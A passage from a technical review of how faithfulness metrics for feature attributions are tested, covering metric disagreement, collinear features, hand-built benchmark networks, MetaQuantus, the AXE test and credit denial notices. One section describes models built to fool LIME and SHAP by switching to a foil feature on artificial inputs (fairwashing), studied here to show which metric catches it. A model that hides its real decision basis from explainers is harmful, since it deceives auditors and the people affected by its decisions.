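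One interpretation of the disagreement, argued by Shanklin and colleagues, is that faithfulness is underspecified, because it is unclear which claim about the model an explanation makes. Tests of different claims should be expected to disagree, even with better measurement.

Alternatively, some tests may be poor measurements. Shanklin and colleagues quote *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2025), which concludes that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr and colleagues, 2023) on how an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

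Some of the best evidence that the tests measure poorly comes from Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), who borrowed reliability checks from psychological testing in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 86% accuracy, and explained its output on all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. They scored each one by AOPC and by the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

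On AOPC, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when the average colour replaced the erased pixels, and SHAP ranked first when random colours replaced them. Both rules are meant to erase the same pixels, so this difference looks like measurement error, although Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement can also be part of the claim.

Tomsett and colleagues also ran AOPC in reverse, removing the pixels ranked least relevant first, which should barely change the score if the explanation is good. This reversed the ranking of methods. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes relevance back through the network, did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. One reason is that painting an edge in the average colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so the test doesn't remove the information it was supposed to. Another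 is that an edge detector ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and removing them barely affects the network's score. The edge map may be right that these areas matter little to the network, but only by luck.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. For the single-pixel correlation, alpha never exceeded 0.18. A low alpha means that an average over many images is a poor guide to the next one. It doesn't prove that a test is faulty, since one method may really be better on some images and worse on others. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one model, not as a general finding. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation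 Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and proposes training the model differently to make the rankings more consistent.

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared tests by their diagnosticity, which is how often a test gives a better result to the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, they paired real explanations with random ones. They used BERT and a convolutional network on three text datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each combination.

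| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency gap | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adding words from least to most important) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
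| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last test is a poor one because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs of explanations tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and require few runs of the model.

Two tests can both have high diagnosticity and still disagree. If each is right about three quarters of the time, they could agree on as few as half of the pairs. Separating real explanations from random ones is also easier than ranking real ones. For one of the study's example sentences, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranks last of four methods on the sufficiency gap and first on the share of words to delete. The ranks are reversed for leave-one-out values.

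Better measurement doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) changes comprehensiveness and sufficiency to account for the size of each attribution. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, and the new versions did better in 16 of 18 cases. The tests still ranked the attribution methods differently. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to extend diagnosticity to natural-language explanations.

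Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, which compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (another name for leave-one-out values). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 datasets. For each class, they explained up to five examples that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong. They grouped the results into ten bands by the model's F1 score.

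One of their tests, the faithfulness estimate, compares attributions with the changes in the output when features change, and runs from −1 to 1. Another, selectivity, removes features in order of importance, and lower is better. For examples that the models got right, the band averages were:

| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
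| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

The faithfulness estimate separates the three methods sharply, but their average selectivity scores never differ by more than about 0.04 within a band. Kernel SHAP has the better faithfulness estimate in all ten bands, while LIME has slightly better selectivity in eight of them.

Pereira and colleagues attribute feature ablation's high estimates to the procedure it shares with the test, which is to change features and record the effect. They also think LIME's unstable results may come from its settings, so the low scores may not apply to LIME in general.

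Both interpretations are therefore right about some of the evidence. When two procedures meant to measure the same quantity diverge, as the two colour replacements do, at least one of them measures it badly. Tests that measure different properties, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can disagree even with perfect measurement, as they do on the review. Treating every disagreement as a legitimate difference of purpose would shield tests that don't work from criticism. Averaging the tests would produce a score that doesn't correspond to any claim a reader might take from the explanation.

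### Collinear features and retrained models

So far the model has stayed the same while the tests changed. Rankings can also change when someone retrains the model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. Their rankings are global, so each feature has one attribution per model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. The three words have narrow meanings here:

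- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher attribution than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the sum property.

The proof relies on what is called the Rashomon property. For any two features j and k in a collinear group, some model gives j the higher attribution and another gives it to k. A complete ranking has to place one of them higher, say j. A stable ranking must then place j higher for both models. But a faithful ranking of the second model places k higher, which is a contradiction.

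The review shows how this can happen. If A and B always occur together in training, the data don't determine how a model uses them, so one model may give 8 points for A and none for B, and another may do the reverse. Their attributions are (8, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 8, 3, 1), so no single ranking of A and B is correct for both models.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof takes only a few lines, and they have checked it by computer in the proof language Lean. The result's importance depends on how often the Rashomon property holds, and they show that the property follows from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then for any model that favours one of them, exchanging the two inputs gives an equally accurate model that favours the other. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this. If one feature predicts the label better than the other, a training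 procedure with enough data may favour it every time.

The size of the problem also depends on the type of model. LASSO regression can keep one feature of a group and drop the rest. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. For boosted trees, an idealised calculation gives the dominant feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the others, where ρ is the correlation, or 5.26 times at a correlation of 0.9. In experiments, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3, so the formula greatly overstates the effect in these cases. Caraker and colleagues still found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

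Their way out is to give up completeness. They train M models with different random seeds and average the attributions:

$$\bar{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_j(f_i).$$

If each feature in a group dominates equally often, the averages are equal and the method reports a tie. For features that really differ in importance, averaging makes the order more reliable, because the variance falls in proportion to 1/M. To keep the chance of the wrong order below 5%, the number of models has to be about

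$$M \geq 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the true gap between two features' average attributions, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from model to model. As the gap approaches zero, the required number grows without limit, so at some point a tie is the only sensible report. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the formula asks for about 120 models. With 25, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time.

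On artificial data, Caraker and colleagues measured how often the order of two correlated features flipped:

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Average of 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Ranking only pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 22 of 40 |

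Averaging helps, but these results don't test the case in the theorem very well. The order of two interchangeable features would flip half the time, no matter how many models one averaged. Flip rates below 20% for single models suggest that most of these pairs really did differ in importance, at least in the training samples.

Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. The average of (8, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 8, 3, 1) is (4, 4, 3, 1), which is a fair summary of what the training procedure tends to produce. But if the deployed model uses only A, the average gives B 4 points even though deleting B never changes that model's score. The average's infidelity on that model over all masks is 8, compared with 0 for the model's own vector. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own attributions alongside the average, with a warning that the order within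 a correlated group may change after retraining.

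## Checking the tests against known answers and fitting them to a use

Tests of explanations can disagree, and some may be poor measurements, so researchers also check the tests themselves. They look for cases where they already know which explanation should score best, or at least which results would suggest a problem with the test.

### Models built by hand

The most direct way to know the right explanation is to build the model. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small neural networks so that each performs one known operation. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring after a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug. Lee, Wong and colleagues find the right attributions by replacing features with a baseline value, usually 0.

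Lee and colleagues use these networks to score attribution methods, but a researcher can also use the same networks to check a test, by running it on the right attributions and some wrong ones and seeing which score better.

Even a fully known model can have more than one correct set of attributions. For the four-word review, the leave-one-out vector (0, 0, 3, 1) and the Shapley vector (4, 4, 3, 1) are both correct. Whoever builds the benchmark therefore has to choose one kind of attribution as the answer, which favours methods that produce that kind.

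Lee and colleagues acknowledge a second objection, that built networks may not resemble trained ones. They therefore trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored the methods on both kinds of network. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions (lower is better).

| Method | Cancelling features: built | Trained | Logical "or": built | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
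| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

The objection has some merit. Sampled Shapley values clearly beat integrated gradients for cancelling features on the built network, but the two methods perform about equally on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the built network concentrates the conflict in a few hidden units, which fall to zero and pass no gradient back. A trained network probably spreads it over many neurons.

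Trained networks have the opposite weakness, because they may not follow the intended rule. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every background appeared equally often with every shape, DeepLIFT, a method that passes the output back through the network, put 94% of its attribution inside the shape. The share fell to 52% when some shapes usually appeared on particular backgrounds. DeepLIFT may still have been accurate in the second case, since that network had probably learned to use the background.

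Models built to have known answers work best for finding plain errors. On one such network, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 when it should have had almost none. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the popular software library Captum, which applied a normalisation step to the final probabilities instead of the logits. Correcting this reduced the error to 0.

### Data with nothing to learn

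Another check uses data in which nothing predicts the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and its newer version ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The models performed at chance, so no token position should have come out as important more often than any other.

They recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first, over 1,000 test sequences and ten random seeds. They then measured how far the positions of these top-ranked tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. For full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16.

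Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap did not reveal the problem. On a second dataset, of varied punctuation marks, both were close to 0 for all six methods. Normally a gap near 0 is excellent and a comprehensiveness near 0 is terrible, but here both were near 0 only because the output hardly changed whatever the researchers removed. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these scores can't detect such bias in a model that has failed to learn its task. They suggest treating near-zero scores as a warning about the model.

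It is less certain that the biased attributions were unfaithful. Because the labels were random, the data contained no evidence for them, but the network may still have responded slightly more to some positions than to others. Recording only the top token hides how small that difference is. Kamp and colleagues argue that some of the bias must come from the methods, because the methods disagree about the same networks. But methods could also disagree because they measure different quantities.

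They therefore added a task that the models could learn, detecting statements about cause and effect. Each input contained three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of them. An unbiased method should select the strongest sentence wherever it appears, and so choose each position equally often. The models' F1 scores were above 0.98, and the remaining biases were mostly small, though attributions for BERT were biased towards the last sentence.

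### Random explanations of equal size

A good test should also rank real explanations above random ones. Comprehensiveness did so about three quarters of the time in the diagnosticity study. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* reports that the two prediction-gap tests, PGI and PGU, did worse. These tests add noise to the most and least important features, respectively, and both ranked a random explainer surprisingly well among seven attribution methods on four tabular datasets.

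The random explanation must be the same size as the real one, because removing more text usually lowers the score more. This is easy for rationales but harder for tests that use the magnitude of each attribution, because these tests may remove far more text for a vector with many high values than for one with a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects such scores for the amount of information each method is expected to lose. Its curves also show whether a method finds a small amount of sufficient evidence or spreads its attributions over everything that matters.

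### Harmless and disruptive changes

When nobody knows the right explanation, a researcher can still check whether a test gives steady results. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, do this with a framework called MetaQuantus. It changes either the input or the network's weights in two ways:

- A minor change, such as noise of at most 0.001 per pixel, keeps the predicted class the same. The test's scores should stay similar, and so should its ranking of attribution methods.
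- A disruptive change, such as noise of up to 1 per pixel, alters the predicted class. The scores should change clearly and get worse.

Each requirement gives one number between 0 and 1, and MetaQuantus averages the four. On ImageNet photographs, pixel flipping, a form of deletion test, scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. None of the ten tests examined came close to 1, but a perfect score is hardly attainable because one of the four numbers is an average p-value, which is near 0.5 if minor changes have only random effects.

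The stability of the rankings is easier to interpret, because shuffling the three attribution methods at random would leave a method's rank unchanged a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation did about as well as chance, giving a method the same rank in 34% of cases after minor changes to the images and 33% after minor changes to the weights. Pixel flipping kept the same rank in 71% and 72% of cases.

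The requirement for disruptive changes is more debatable. MetaQuantus computes a new explanation for the disrupted network, and that explanation may be perfectly faithful to the disrupted network. A good test of faithfulness should then give it a high score.

Hedström and colleagues say that their framework measures reliability (consistency) but not validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to). A test that rewarded smooth heat maps might do well on all four numbers without showing anything about how the network reached its answer, because slight noise leaves a map smooth and scrambled weights make it ragged.

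### AXE

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* also proposes a new test, AXE, which needs neither a right answer nor altered inputs. It works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for an input, ignoring their signs.
2. In the dataset, find the k real inputs closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs on these neighbours.
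4. Repeat for every input, and report how often the prediction is correct.

The paper bases its case for AXE on three principles. A test shouldn't compare every input's explanation with the same fixed answer, its result should reflect changes in the model, and that result shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. PGI and PGU violate the last principle because they add artificial noise. The paper also argues that tests of this kind favour LIME and SHAP, which rely on artificial inputs too. That argument applies better to infidelity than to PGI, which uses only the order of the attributions.

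In the earlier example, the model outputs 1 when X1 is above 0, and PGI barely separated the right explanation from the wrong one. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the point (2, 2), an explanation that ranks X1 first leads to neighbours that all have output 1, so AXE is about 1. An explanation that ranks X2 first leads to neighbours from two clusters with different outputs, so AXE is about 0.5.

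A harder test used models built to fool LIME or SHAP. These models base their decisions about real people on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but switch to an irrelevant "foil" feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The resulting explanation names the foil and hides the use of the protected attribute, which is called fairwashing. The researchers wrote explanations that named either the protected attribute or a foil, and checked which kind each metric scored higher. AXE scored the correct explanation higher for all ten models, PGI for seven and PGU for three. On one lending model, PGI scored the correct explanation 0.032 and the foil explanation 0.148, while AXE scored them 1.000 and 0.680.

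In that case, PGI correctly detected that noise in the foil changes the model's output. But an auditor wants to know how the model treats actual applicants, and AXE was the better test for that purpose.

AXE is limited too, because a score of 0.75 means little without a baseline. With the word frequencies from the necessity example, 75% of reviews with D are positive, but so are 72.5% of all reviews. Naming D would therefore score hardly better than naming a word that the model ignored.

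Like conditional sampling, AXE can give credit to a feature the model never uses, if it always occurs with one the model does use. A fairwasher could exploit this by naming a close proxy for race instead of an unrelated foil. In effect, AXE tests whether the named features are sufficient to predict the output across real inputs. The AXE paper applies it only to tabular data.

### Credit denial notices

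Which claim a user should test depends on what the explanation is for, so no check of this kind can determine it. Shanklin and colleagues work through one case in which the law provides considerable guidance. In the United States, a creditor that denies an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. This requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it.

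Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons a creditor gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, but doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on applying these duties to complex algorithms, and in 2026 it changed other parts of the regulation, but creditors must still give accurate reasons.

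The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing reasons. One of its examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure based on Shapley values, for which the bank later filed a patent application:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
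2. Choose an approved applicant's profile as the reference.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, starting from the reference profile.
4. Report the factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice supports part of this design. The notice explains why the bank denied the application instead of approving it, so the reference should be an approved profile. It should also help applicants see where they fell short, which is a reason to choose a profile close to the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

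The law gives less guidance on interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

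Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Applying the earlier tests to this example produces three different notices. With all four problems, the applicant's log-odds are 9.5 above the reference.

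| Two reasons given | Rule that selects them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | Largest Shapley values; smallest gap | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, high credit use | Largest effects when corrected alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| Short history, late payments | Highest comprehensiveness | 7 | 6.5 |

The second notice suits an applicant who can correct only one thing. But it lists two factors when correcting either would be enough, and its rule, like leave-one-out values, gives no credit to redundant factors.

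Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting justifies the choice of reference but does not settle how to treat interactions. Grouping features could help. If the bank treated credit history and credit use as one factor, that factor would have a Shapley value of 4 and come first on the notice.

### Running all three tests on one attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Three items describe the question: the model and score, the features and how the explanation displays them, and the reference input. Four describe the method: the replacement rule, the masks or path, the properties it guarantees, and the sampling budget with its random seeds. The last three concern evidence: a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes.

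A joint test of faithfulness, sufficiency and minimality can use the same information in this order:

1. **Fix the claim.** Decide whether the explanation is a set, a ranking or a list of points, and what a reader will do with it.
2. **Fix the replacement rule.** Choose the rule that matches the claim, check how the model behaves on masked inputs, and repeat the main results with a second rule.
3. **Fix the masks.** Draw them to resemble the changes the reader cares about, and set some aside before computing any attributions.
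4. **Test faithfulness.** Compare predicted and actual changes in the score, or measure comprehensiveness if the explanation is only a set.
5. **Test sufficiency.** Measure the gap when only the named features remain, and R-squared on the held-out masks if readers will use the numbers.
6. **Test minimality.** Set a standard, then try removing each feature from the rationale while the rest of the input stays masked.
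7. **Report every size.** At each length, give the result for random explanations of the same size, with an interval for the difference across inputs.

The baseline in the last step can change the verdict. The table applies this baseline to the Shapley ranking of the review, with deletion as the replacement rule. The random columns show averages over all sets of the same size.

| Words named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Random | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Random |
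|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| {A, B} | 8 | 3.3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| {A, B, C} | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The pair {A, B} is far more comprehensive than a random pair but slightly less sufficient. If the standard is a positive label, the pair isn't minimal, because one of its words can be removed without changing the label. Adding up the Shapley values of the words each mask keeps predicts the model's output with an R-squared of 0.45 over all masks. Shuffling the four values among the words gives 0.24 on average, so more than half of the 0.45 doesn't depend on which word gets which value.

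The checklist is weaker on this point, since it requires only one measure of faithfulness and no random baseline. An author could try several measures and report only the most flattering one. In Sarpong and Commey's illustration, a model predicts the probability that a borrower will default, and the report gives an infidelity of 0.012. Because infidelity is a squared error, that small figure corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points.

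The checklist's sanity check is still worth adding. The researcher scrambles the model's weights and recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they don't depend on what the model has learned. A method can pass this check and still be unfaithful.

Sarpong and Commey also suggest checks for when two attribution methods disagree. The first is to confirm that both explain the same score in terms of the same features. The next is to compare their replacement rules and reference inputs, and to rerun each method with a larger sampling budget to see how much of the difference is noise. The methods really conflict only if they still disagree after these checks.

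For features inside a network, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend similar precautions. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different experimental methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues advise researchers to:

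- run the method on a null case, such as a random model, and confirm that the results get worse;
- test on new kinds of input and on random samples of the data instead of chosen examples;
- report failures;
- intervene on the components instead of relying on correlations.

They also warn that a study can pass a checklist like this one and still be wrong, so auditors should treat it as one part of their assessment.
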